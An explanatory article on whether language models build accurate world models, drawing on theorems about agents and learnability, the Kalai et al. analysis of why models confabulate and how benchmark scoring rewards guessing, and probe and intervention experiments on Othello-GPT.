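# Whether AI systems model reality accurately

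## What it means for a model to represent the world

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, that takes in text and computes a probability for every piece of text that might come next. Products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. People ask them factual questions, such as how a drug or a contract works, and increasingly use them as agents, which act over many steps through tools such as a browser or a command line. These uses all depend on the output being accurate, but the network computes a prediction about text. Researchers therefore ask whether a network that predicts text well also represents the world the text is about, how accurate that representation is, and whether it affects the output.

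### How text prediction leaves knowledge behind

The pieces of text are called tokens, and each is a short word or part of a longer one. During training, engineers run the network over an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. At each point, a program compares the network's probabilities with the token that came next and adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to make that token slightly more probable. Developers usually then train the network further by rewarding helpful answers and completed tasks.

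Fisher (2024), a philosopher at Cardiff University, roughly describes training as giving each word something like a map reference, with hundreds or thousands of coordinates instead of two. "Dog" and "cat" might share a coordinate related to being a pet and differ on one related to noises, so that "dogs bark" gets a high probability and "cats bark" a low one. After "The dog barks at the", both "cat" and "postman" are probable, and the model picks between them with some randomness. A model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" because those words occur together in the training text far more often than the same phrase with "Berlin", so the answer is true because the training text mostly agrees on the truth.

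The weights stay fixed once training ends, so only the network's internal activity varies from one input to the next. This activity consists of long lists of numbers, the intermediate results between the input text and the output probabilities. The network is a stack of layers, and each layer turns one list into another. If the network represents anything about the particular situation a text describes, the representation must be somewhere in that activity.

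Fixed weights also explain why a model's knowledge has a cutoff date. Developers must stop collecting text at some point, and later events don't affect the weights. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an answer that names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which Jon Fosse won. A model whose training data end in 2022 has no information about the winner, but the name of a perennial favourite is still a probable continuation. A search tool can add newer text to the input, but it doesn't change the weights.

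### A walker on a line

*When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) notes that the term "world model" has no precise definition. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of over 400 works, found that in computer vision the term often means a generator of video or 3D scenes, and in robotics a learned simulator that helps a machine plan. Here, it means more narrowly a representation, inside a network, of the states of some domain and how they change. A state is everything about a situation that affects what can happen next.

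Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, put the core of this formally. A world model consists of a set of states, Φ, and a mapping φ that assigns to every possible input x a state φ(x). One of their test cases is small enough to do by hand. A walker stands on a line of five positions, numbered 1 to 5, and starts at position 1. At each step the walker moves right (R), moves left (L) or stays (S). There is no moving left from 1 or right from 5. The input is the record of moves so far, and the state is the walker's present position:

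- φ(R, R, L) = 2
- φ(S, R, S) = 2
- φ(R, R, S) = 3

The top two records differ in their first and last moves, but both end at 2, so the same things can happen to the walker afterwards. A network that represents the line must treat these two records alike and treat the record that ends at 3 differently. Vafa and colleagues call the first requirement respecting state and the second distinguishing state. A world model that meets both is coherent.

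Soundness is much weaker than coherence but easily mistaken for it. A model is sound if it never produces a continuation that its domain forbids. A network that outputs "stay" every time never breaks a rule of the line, yet it contains no information about where the walker is. Even the full list of permitted moves is a poor test, because positions 2, 3 and 4 all permit the same three. Only longer sequences of moves distinguish 2 from 4, since the walker can go right three times from 2 but just once from 4.

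Vafa and colleagues trained five kinds of network on random walks of 100 moves. On the five-position line, the move that each network ranked highest was legal 100% of the time, but always ranking "stay" highest would earn the same score. They then trained the networks further on small data sets that gave each position a 0 or a 1 at random, and checked how the networks labeled other walks. A network that relies on position should give the same label to all walks that end in the same place. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, scored 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The LSTM, an older design that processes a sequence one step at a time, scored 0.78 and 0.92. Scores were high on the shortest lines and fell as the line grew. These are toy networks, and the test measures what they learn from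 further training, which is only indirect evidence of what they already contain. Still, a perfect legality score is evidently very weak evidence that position guides the network.

### Present, used, accurate

The question of whether a model represents the world combines three questions. The first is whether the model's internal activity contains information about the world. The second is whether the network uses that information to compute its output. The third is whether the representation is accurate, including in cases unlike those the model learned from.

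*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives exact conditions for a network to contain a world model and to use it. The world W gives rise to data X, the early part of the network turns X into internal activity Z, and the later part turns Z into an output Y. The activity contains a world model M, a summary of the world that a person could understand, if some simple function can read M off Z. The summary read off Z must match the one obtained directly from W. The function must be simple because a complicated enough one could compute M itself, and the result would then show nothing about the network.

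Their main example is a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons turned out to track whether the reviewer was pleased or annoyed. In this example, the world is the reviewers and their feelings, and M is the sentiment.

Li and colleagues add conditions that rule out trivial cases. If an equally simple function could extract the same information from the raw input, the network has contributed nothing. Even counts of which words occur near which others contain a rough map of geography. Li and colleagues therefore want more work before anyone concludes that a language model learned the layout of the world's places found inside it. It is also uninteresting to find sentiment inside a network whose task is to label sentiment.

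A network can contain a map of something without using it. Its activity might have two parts, with a good map in one and later layers that use only the other. Radford and colleagues tested whether the review network uses its sentiment neuron. When they held the neuron's value at zero, the network produced negative text, and when they held it at one, it produced positive text. So the network does use the neuron, although sentiment alone hardly determines which character comes next.

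Whether a system makes accurate predictions is a separate question from whether it has a world model. A program could predict every board in a game of tic-tac-toe by looking up the sequence of moves in a table, and Li and colleagues see no point in saying that such a program has a model of the game. Conversely, Liu and colleagues point out that a network could contain an excellent internal chessboard and still output overconfident falsehoods when its input shows only part of the game. Networks are also likely to mix world models with heuristics, which are rules that give right answers in familiar cases without representing why they are right. Investigations of Othello-GPT, a small network trained on records of the board game Othello, found both an internal board and brittle heuristics. For general-purpose systems, Li and colleagues speculate that the most anyone can hope to find is a local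 world model, which operates for some inputs and not for others.

The available methods match these questions fairly well. A probe is a simple predictor that researchers train to read a fact, such as the walker's position, from the network's internal activity. It can show only that the information is present, because activity with thousands of dimensions will probably allow some simple function to pick out a feature of the world that the rest of the network ignores. An intervention tests whether the network uses the information. Researchers deliberately change the activity, for example by holding the sentiment neuron at a fixed value, and check whether the output changes as expected. A failed intervention is harder to interpret, because a transformer may hold the same information at several layers and changing one of them may not be enough. Behavioural tests measure accuracy by comparing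 outputs with the truth, and unfamiliar cases test whether that accuracy lasts. A network trained on taxi routes, for instance, directs ordinary trips well but fails far more often when there are detours.

Researchers disagree about which kind of evidence to prioritize. Vafa and colleagues distrust probes because many different maps may be readable from the same activity, and a probe cannot show which one the network uses. Li and colleagues distrust behaviour because a lookup table could produce the same outputs. Both criticisms are correct, which is a good reason to want all three kinds of evidence about the same network.

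### Wrong about what?

Calling an output inaccurate requires a standard, and the right standard isn't always obvious. Suppose a passage in the input says that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. If a model is asked where Holmes lives and answers that he is fictional and has no real address, its answer is true but contradicts the passage. Liu and colleagues conclude that every test of accuracy needs three explicit choices: a reference world that fixes what is true, a statement of how much of that world the model can see, and a rule for conflicts between sources. Each checkable claim in an output is then true, false or unknown, and the output fails if at least one is false. Open questions have no complete reference world, so testers use a bounded source, such as a snapshot of Wikipedia or a set of clinical guidelines, and measure agreement with that source.

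The things a model can be wrong about fall into four groups:

- Facts, such as who won a prize.
- How things work. Whether birds could still fly if gravity doubled is a question that no list of facts answers; the answer has to follow from mechanisms.
- The input or situation in front of it. An article reports that a company missed analysts' expectations and the summary has it exceeding them. Or a web page offers a button marked "Confirm Payment" and the agent tries to click one marked "Submit", which does not exist.
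- Itself: what its training data cover, what it can do, what today's date is, whether it is in a test or in real use. Some agents have treated real computer systems as simulated ones.

The groups matter because a fix for one may not help with another. Liu and colleagues argue that looking things up in documents greatly reduces factual errors but barely helps a model track a running program, because the correct answer then depends on the program's state.

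A network that represents the world accurately can also produce a bad output. An agent may represent the web page correctly but choose a poor plan. Or training may have rewarded confident answers, so that the output is a flat assertion even where the network's internal activity reflects uncertainty. Liu and colleagues distinguish both problems from errors of world modelling. The distinction is sensible but much harder to apply in practice, because a confident false sentence looks the same whatever caused it.

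### "Hallucination", "confabulation", or neither

Such sentences are usually called "hallucinations", but the meaning of the word has changed over time. Liu and colleagues trace it to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source text. Summarisation researchers then used it for any passage that the source does not support, even if the passage is true. Later it came to mean false statements in general and, more recently, also actions that do not fit an agent's surroundings.

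"Hallucination" also suggests faulty perception, but a language model completing a sentence isn't perceiving anything. "Confabulation" is a more accurate term. In psychology, it means filling gaps in memory with plausible details, without intending to deceive. For language models, it can mean a false or unsupported statement presented as if it were known. Liu and colleagues think replacing "hallucination" altogether is unrealistic, and the word still appears in the names of many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions).

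Some philosophers reject the terms "hallucinate" and "confabulate" for a language model's false statements, because both imply that the model was trying to report facts and failed. They draw on Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit*, which defines a bullshitter as someone indifferent to whether what he says is true, unlike a liar, who keeps track of the truth in order to hide it. They argue that a model computes probable text, and that the same computation produces its true sentences and its false ones. On this view, a false sentence is not a malfunction, and even the model's correct answers are bullshit in Frankfurt's sense.

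Fisher accepts only part of this. She doubts that a mindless system can be indifferent, since indifference may itself be a state of mind. Such a system may not even be saying anything, any more than the wind says "shhh" when it blows through the trees. She therefore proposes a definition that doesn't require a mind: a system bullshits when it answers a fact-seeking question with a statement it has not assessed for truth or falsity. Plain next-word generation meets this definition, but a system that checks its draft against outside sources or passes the question to a calculator does not, even if the check fails or the sources are poor.

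Fisher's trial shows how hard it is to tell from outside whether a model represents the world. In October 2023 she asked ChatGPT to describe the time when John Major, the former British prime minister, fell in a pond. She knew of no such event. ChatGPT described a garden party in the summer of 1992, with photographers present and Major smiling good-naturedly as he climbed out. When she asked the same question in November, it replied that no such incident was on record. It looked as if someone had added a check, but Fisher notes that other users could still get false stories from the same or similar questions.

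The bullshit objection is strongest as a warning about the training objective, which rewards probable text whether or not it is true. It is a weaker objection to judging models by their accuracy, because a barometer has no aims either and its reading can still be wrong. Fisher's definition also depends on the premise that unaided text generation involves no assessment of truth, which she says is so as far as anyone knows. If a network's internal activity separated true statements from false ones, and its output depended on that separation, the network would be performing something like a check without an outside source.

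## What theory says prediction can and cannot teach

Some researchers have tried to settle by theory alone whether training on text could produce a network that represents the world. One argument is that text alone can't teach meaning, while according to two theorems, any sufficiently capable agent must contain a model of its environment. These claims mostly concern different things, so they conflict less than they appear to. How much they imply about a real language model depends on their assumptions.

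### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), argue that a system that learns only from linguistic form cannot learn meaning. They define form as whatever is observable in language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between expressions and the intents speakers might use them to communicate. These intents are about things outside language, such as a window that somebody wants open. Text contains the expressions but not the intents, so the relation between them is missing from the training data.

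In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two castaways, A and B, live on separate islands and send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented, the octopus gets by with "Cool idea, great job!", because B often sent that in reply to similar messages. Then a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon from the few sticks she has, and the octopus has nothing useful to send. Bender and Koller gave A's question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and it replied "You're not going to get away with this!"

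In a cleaner case, Bender and Koller imagine a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, but not on the results of running any of it, that must then give a program's output. They argue that more code would not help, because code alone does not contain the link between a program and its behaviour.

The octopus argument contains both a definition and a prediction. It defines meaning as a link to things outside text, from which it follows almost immediately that text alone doesn't supply meaning. *Understanding Natural Language Understanding Systems. A Critical Analysis* (2023) treats the octopus as a variant of John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following rulebooks and understands none of it. The argument also predicts that the octopus would fail a sensitive enough test. This prediction has held up less well, since language models now write working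 programs and handle practical questions far better than GPT-2 did.

However, current models learn from more than form, so they are not clean counterexamples. Bender and Koller exempt systems trained on text paired with photographs or with labels for how passages relate. They also concede that some Java code contains unit tests, which list inputs and expected outputs, and that these would partially ground a learner equipped to interpret them. Rewards for completing tasks plausibly provide grounding too.

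Other replies attack the argument more directly. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) rejects the idea that text is mere form, because people use language to store experience and facts, so "learning from language is learning about our world". *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (Guerzhoy, 2024) describes an undergraduate lecture built around a counterargument from simplicity. One version of such an argument is that so many texts agree about ropes and coconuts most simply because ropes and coconuts exist and behave in certain ways. A learner that favours simple explanations might therefore arrive at something like the world behind the text. But this depends on the learner's inductive bias, the kind of pattern it tends to infer when the data fit several, and the argument does not guarantee that a neural network has the right one.

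*On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) instead questions the standard for understanding. One could say that a system understands language if it appears to do so to an average interrogator in an unrestricted conversation. A system that met this definition would count as understanding language, whatever its training data lacked.

From enough records of the walker's moves, a learner could work out that the line has five positions and how far the walker is from each end. But the records would be the same if the walker started at the right-hand end and "R" meant a step to the left. The learner could therefore recover the structure of the line from the records, but not which real direction "R" refers to. The octopus argument is about reference, whereas a world model, in the sense of states and how they change, requires only structure. A network trained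 on text could therefore have an accurate world model even if Bender and Koller are entirely right about meaning.

### What coping with change requires

The theorems about agents instead assume that a system performs well and derive what it must contain. Researchers had long disagreed about whether such a system needs an internal model of the world. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour needs no internal one. People often cite a 1970 result by Conant and Ashby, the "good regulator theorem", for the opposite view. But *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) points out that the theorem only establishes that some optimal controller is a fixed function of the system's state, and that this function could be trivial.

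Richens and Everitt prove a more substantial result about causal models. A causal model consists of variables, arrows that show which variables directly affect which, and the probability of each variable's values given its causes. Unlike a table of correlations, it predicts what happens when somebody forces a variable to take a new value. In their setting, an agent observes some of the variables, makes a decision and receives a score. Its regret is the gap between its expected score and the best achievable one. Somebody then changes the environment and tells the agent what changed, and the agent must decide well without further practice.

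Suppose an agent makes optimal decisions under every local change to every variable, and under every random mixture of such changes. Richens and Everitt prove that its decisions then determine the arrows and probabilities of the causal model for all the variables that influence the score. If the agent's regret is small rather than zero, its decisions determine an approximate causal model, with an error roughly proportional to the regret. Conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to make low-regret decisions.

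The proof works by finding the points at which the agent changes its decision. For example, an agent decides whether to carry an umbrella, and scores a point for having it in the rain or leaving it at home in dry weather. An observer wants to find q, the probability of rain. The observer tells the agent that, with probability p, somebody will force the weather to be dry, and otherwise leave it alone. The chance of rain is now (1 − p)q, and a perfect agent stops carrying the umbrella once this falls below one half. If the observer raises p gradually and the agent switches at p = 0.375, then 0.625q = 0.5, so q = 0.8. The full proof uses such switching points, across changes to all the variables, to recover the arrows as well as the probabilities.

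Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a certain treatment. To judge the patients' risks correctly from the first day, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. A medical AI would need the same knowledge to do this.

The proof rests on demanding assumptions. The agent must perform well despite changes to any variable in the environment, including ones it can't observe. Its decision must not affect the environment, which is true of diagnosing a patient but not of treating one, although Richens and Everitt expect the proof to extend to decisions that do. They also have to exclude a few finely tuned environments in which some variable never affects the expected score. If the agent performs less well, the model that can be recovered from it omits the weaker causal links.

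The theorem's main limitation for language models is that it applies only to robust agents, so it implies nothing about what a model contains if that model fails when circumstances change. It also does not show that training produces a robust agent. If the training data fit both "X causes Y" and "Y causes X", no method can learn the right direction from those data without further assumptions.

### What reaching many goals requires

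A second theorem, from *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), covers agents whose actions do change the environment. It assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, that every state is reachable from every other, and that the agent always sees the full state. A world model here is an estimate P̂ of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

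The agent receives goals that can require up to n subgoals in order, or offer a choice between such sequences. A maintenance robot, for example, might have to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. The agent needn't be perfect, but on every goal its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If so, anyone with access to its choices can recover a world model whose error satisfies

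|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For an event with P = 0.5 and an agent with no avoidable failures (δ = 0), the error is at most 0.1 if the agent can handle goals of 51 steps, and at most 0.01 if it can handle goals of 5,001. Even an agent that succeeds only a quarter as often as the best possible one (δ = 0.75) has an error of at most 0.2 at 51 steps. Relative to the event's probability, the bound is much looser for rare events. With P = 0.001, 51 steps and no avoidable failures, it allows an error of about 0.006, six times the probability. An agent can therefore meet the bound and still be badly wrong about unlikely outcomes, including dangerous ones.

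This proof also relies on finding the point at which an agent switches between options. Suppose a door opens on 70% of attempts, and an agent must try it 100 times. The observer sets a goal that the agent can meet in either of two ways: the door opens at most r times, or it opens more than r times. A competent agent pursues the second option when r is small and the first when r is large, and it should switch at about r = 70. Its actions reveal which option it is pursuing, so the observer can find the switch and infer how often the door opens. Repeating this for every action and outcome recovers the environment's probabilities without examining the agent's internals.

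Richens and colleagues tried this on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents violated the theorem's assumption because each failed completely on some goals. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and its error shrank as the agents became able to handle longer goals, at about the rate in the formula. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a very small environment.

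The result depends on the length of the goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent whose goals concern only the next step can be optimal while its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities. It needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. This limit does not carry over to next-token predictors, because a network trained on text must output probabilities, while the agent outputs only a choice.

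The theorem implies that an agent "contains" a world model only in the sense that its choices, over all goals and histories, carry enough information to reconstruct the environment. An enormous lookup table with a good action for every case would qualify, although Li and colleagues would not count it as having a world model. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they prove the model exists, not that the agent uses it for planning or anything else. They also note that an agent with an excellent world model could plan badly, in which case the theorem would not apply to it.

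Their proof covers only agents that observe their environment completely, and no language model does. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) argues that the conclusion also holds when the agent sees only part of the environment's state. Even if it does, only tests can show whether a given language model meets the performance condition.

Together, the two theorems imply that an agent needs more knowledge to cope with a changed environment than to reach new goals in an unchanged one. An agent can plan well knowing only that low barometer readings and storms tend to occur together, until somebody tampers with the barometer. Then it also needs to know whether one causes the other. Success at many ordinary tasks is therefore weaker evidence of causal knowledge than success after the environment changes.

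### Naming a language and speaking it

A language model gets most of its knowledge from examples. The classic theory of learning from examples treats a language as a set of valid strings, such as English sentences or legal sequences of chess moves. An adversary picks a language from a list of candidates and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, so that every string eventually appears. The learner must at some point name the right language and never change its answer again.

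In 1967 E. Mark Gold proved that this is impossible in general. *Generation through the lens of learning theory* (2024) recounts that it is impossible even for some families of languages that finite automata produce. Finite automata are machines with a fixed, finite set of states, such as the walker's line.

For example, suppose the candidates are "all whole numbers", "all from 0 up", "all from −1 up", "all from −2 up" and so on. The adversary reveals 0, 1, 2, ... until the learner answers "all from 0 up", which it must eventually do because that could be correct. The adversary then reveals −1 and continues until the learner answers "all from −1 up", then reveals −2, and so on. Every whole number eventually appears, so the right answer is "all whole numbers", but the learner keeps changing its answer forever.

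Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, set the learner an easier task. It must produce new strings from the language without having to name it, and after some finite point all of these strings must be valid. They proved that a single algorithm can do this for every countable list of candidates, meaning any list that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In the example, the learner will never be wrong if it adds one to the largest number it has seen.

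The general algorithm is similarly cautious. A learner that adopted any candidate consistent with the examples might settle on one that is too large, and no later example would correct it. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) describes how Kleinberg and Mullainathan avoid this. Their algorithm arranges consistent candidates in a chain, each contained in the ones before it, and generates from a candidate far along the chain. After enough examples, the chain includes the true language. Every later candidate is a subset of it, so strings from those candidates are valid.

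The learner that keeps adding one loses breadth, because it never produces a negative number, even when negative numbers are valid. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) notes that Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether some such loss is unavoidable. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) shows that it is for broad classes of languages, where a model that goes beyond its training examples either produces some invalid strings or misses part of the valid range.

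*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) applies these results to world models. A sound model produces no invalid continuations, and a complete model produces every valid one. In general, a model that is both sound and complete cannot be learned from samples, but one that is only sound can be, in principle. This guarantee is modest because a sound model may still leave out valid continuations.

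Neither result describes how real networks learn. In Gold's setting, an adversary can order the examples as unhelpfully as it likes, and the learner has to be exactly right. Real training text also carries information about how often things occur. Exact next-token prediction after every possible sequence would be enough to recover a finite automaton, though no finite sample can guarantee that exactness. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm is not a neural network, and in general there is no fixed limit on how many examples it needs. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* describes such a limit only for finite lists of candidate languages. So examples alone don't guarantee that a learner will find the true structure of a domain, but these results don't rule out that a network with a suitable inductive bias could find it.

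### Why true training text still leads to false statements

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's learner keeps its output valid by staying within a safe part of the language. A language model can't easily do that, because its training rewards it for matching the whole range of the training text. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use this to explain confabulation. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although his birthday is in autumn.

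Their central result connects producing errors with failing to recognise them. They divide a set of plausible statements into valid statements V and errors E, and assume, generously, that the training text contains only valid ones. The error rate, err, is the probability that the base model (the model trained only to predict text) generates a statement from E.

The model can also serve as a judge of validity. Half the test statements come from the training distribution, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random. The judge accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. If m is the share of valid test statements that the judge wrongly rejects and f is the share of errors that it wrongly accepts, its misclassification rate, err_iiv (for "Is-It-Valid"), is (m + f)/2.

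Both kinds of mistake imply that the model generates errors:

- The judge accepts f × |E| errors, and the model gives each a probability above 1/|E|. The model therefore generates accepted errors with probability at least f.
- The rejected valid statements make up a share m of the training distribution. If the model is calibrated, it gives rejected statements a total probability close to m, with a discrepancy of at most δ. But each rejected valid statement gets at most 1/|E|, so together they can account for at most |V|/|E|. The remainder, at least m − |V|/|E| − δ, must fall on rejected errors.

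Adding the two amounts gives

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

A single unknown birthday, with one valid date and 364 errors, illustrates the formula. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date. It is wrong on the half of the test made up of valid dates and right on the half made up of errors, so err_iiv = 1/2. The discrepancy δ is zero. The formula therefore gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

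The derivation requires δ to be small, but it doesn't require a transformer or a model that predicts one word at a time. Kalai and colleagues show that δ measures how much the model could improve its training score by uniformly raising or lowering the probabilities above the threshold. A model that has finished learning should have little to gain from such a simple adjustment. They also cite OpenAI's published results for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

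### Facts that appear once

Birthdays are hard because they follow no pattern, so a model can't infer one that wasn't in its training data. Its error rate is therefore at least the probability that a question concerns a fact missing from that data. A method due to Alan Turing estimates this probability from the share of observations that are singletons, meaning items seen exactly once. If 20 of the 100 butterflies in a net belong to species that the collector has caught only once, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 20%.

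By the same reasoning, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. The errors come from people whose birthdays never appeared in the data. The share of facts that appear once only serves to estimate how common such people are, and the model might have memorised all of those facts. The 20% also assumes that questions come up as often as they do in the training data, so Einstein's birthday counts many times, and a user who asks mostly about obscure people should expect a higher error rate.

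The formal version divides the number of singletons by N, the number of training examples, and subtracts some corrections:

err ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

If the singleton rate is 20% and calibration is perfect, this bound guarantees an error rate of at least about 18% for a hundred million examples, but only about 8% for a million. For ten thousand examples it guarantees nothing. The rule that the minimum error rate equals the singleton rate is therefore an approximation for very large data sets.

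Besides arbitrary facts, errors can arise when a model is unsuited to the pattern it needs to learn. A model that uses only the previous two words cannot reliably choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "was completely out of", so it is wrong half the time when both are equally common. When asked to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3, while DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate reasoning, spelled out the word and found the single D. Training text also contains falsehoods that a model can repeat, so real error rates can be higher than these bounds.

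*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper by Kalai and Vempala, observed that a model which gives every string some positive probability will sometimes produce falsehoods. That is trivial unless one can also say how often. *Innovation* (2026) uses this distinction to criticize the earlier paper's bounds. One of them becomes vacuous once the training corpus is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements, and removing the dependence on corpus size requires a further assumption about how probabilities behave. This criticism doesn't refute the later derivation, but that derivation also gives useful numbers only under certain conditions, as the figures for small N show.

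The bounds also don't make confabulation inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe a program with a calculator and a fixed set of stored answers that says "I don't know" to everything else. It makes no errors, but it also doesn't match the training distribution. Further training can likewise move a language model away from that distribution, so something else must explain why finished products still confabulate.

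### Scoring that rewards guesses

Kalai and colleagues' explanation is that developers train and select models to do well on tests that reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else. A model with probability c of being right earns c points on average by guessing and zero by saying "I don't know", so guessing scores better whenever c is above zero, even at 1 in 365. Of the ten widely used benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit but could still rate an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contained falsehoods.

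They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and charging t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t).

Multiplying by 1 − t gives c(1 − t) − (1 − c)t, which simplifies to c − t. Answering is therefore better than abstaining exactly when c is greater than t. For a model that is 60% confident, the thresholds work out as follows:

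| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

(Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but their formula gives 3.)

Penalising wrong answers is an old idea, and some university entrance exams do it. The proposal differs by stating the confidence threshold for answering and by changing the main benchmarks instead of adding specialised ones. When the threshold is stated, one model can do best at every threshold by adjusting when it answers, whereas with a hidden threshold, the size of the penalty may determine whether a cautious model or a bold one scores better.

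The arithmetic is sound, but its importance depends on how much these tests shape the models. A benchmark score affects a model only if developers choose training methods or reward signals that raise it. According to IBM Think, the company's online magazine, IBM engineer Chris Hay said on an IBM podcast that reinforcement learning has the same flaw when it rewards correct answers and gives nothing for abstaining. That would be a more direct cause than leaderboards, and developers could fix it without waiting for benchmarks to change.

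On the same podcast, Kate Soule, who works on IBM's language models, raised the opposite worry that a model isn't useful if it answers "I don't know" to everything. The penalty rule partly addresses this, since a model also scores lower when it abstains on a question it could have answered. Soule still expects models to confabulate and wants separate systems to check statements against evidence. Kalai and colleagues agree that search reduces errors but point out that right-or-wrong scoring still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing.

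Changing the first stage of training, text prediction, would be riskier. Santosh Vempala, who co-wrote the paper, told IBM Think that developers could penalise "I don't know" less than a wrong next token at this stage. He warned that this might reduce overall performance, because nobody fully understands why the current objective works so well.

The penalty rule also requires a model to act on a reasonable estimate of its own chance of being right. Calibration in the derivation is a much weaker property. It requires only that two totals match at a single threshold, and even a model that spreads its probability evenly over all statements has it. Only measurements can show whether networks have internal signals that separate learned facts from guesses.

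## Experiments with models trained on board games

It is easiest to check whether a network trained on examples has found the structure behind them when researchers know that structure completely, as they do with board games. The moves played so far determine the whole position, so a short program can compute it after every move. The network receives only the list of moves, without the board or the rules, much as a language model receives text without the situation it describes.

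*Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) proposed chess for this reason, and noted that the right notation also makes a network easy to test. If each move is written as a starting square followed by a destination, researchers can enter only the starting square and see which destinations the network predicts. If that square holds a bishop, for example, a network that tracks the board should predict only diagonal moves. This test uses only the network's predictions, while later experiments looked for a representation of the board in the network's internal activity.

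### Othello-GPT

Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares, with four discs in the centre at the start. Each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between itself and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so knowing who played on a square isn't enough to know who owns it now.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in Othello games. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc, and nothing in the input indicated which squares are neighbours. They trained one copy on about 140,000 championship games and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. The copy trained on random games ranked an illegal move first 0.01% of the time, compared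 with 5.17% for the championship copy and 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorised games can't explain this, because a network trained without any of the games that open with C5, one of the four possible first moves, still had an error rate of 0.02%.

Li and colleagues then trained a probe for each square to classify it as black, white or empty from the network's activity. Linear probes, which can only compute weighted sums, got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than their error rate of about 27% on an untrained network. Probes with one extra layer of computation got only 1.7% wrong at the network's best layer, compared with about 25% on an untrained network. An untrained network's activity also contains traces of the moves, so the probes weren't simply computing the board from those traces.

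The network might still have chosen moves without using its internal representation of the board, so Li and colleagues edited that representation. They chose a position and a square, such as one with a white disc, and adjusted the network's activity in small steps until the probe classified the disc as black. They repeated the edit at every layer from the fourth to the last, since changing a single layer was unlikely to be enough. If N moves were legal on the edited board, they compared those moves with the network's N highest-ranked moves and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out.

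Across 1,000 positions, the network made an average of 0.12 errors with the edit and 2.68 without it. In another 1,000 cases, where no legal game could reach the edited board, it averaged 0.06 errors with the edit and 2.59 without it. The network can't have memorised replies to positions that never occur, so this is good evidence that it computes legal moves from its internal representation of the board.

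### "Mine" and "yours"

The linear probes had failed because their labels were the discs' colours. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead labelled each disc "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move. Linear probes then classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with about 75% for colour labels. The network predicts moves for both players, and the same rules apply to both, so ownership is more useful to it than colour. A black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so no fixed weighted sum of the ownership signals gives its colour.

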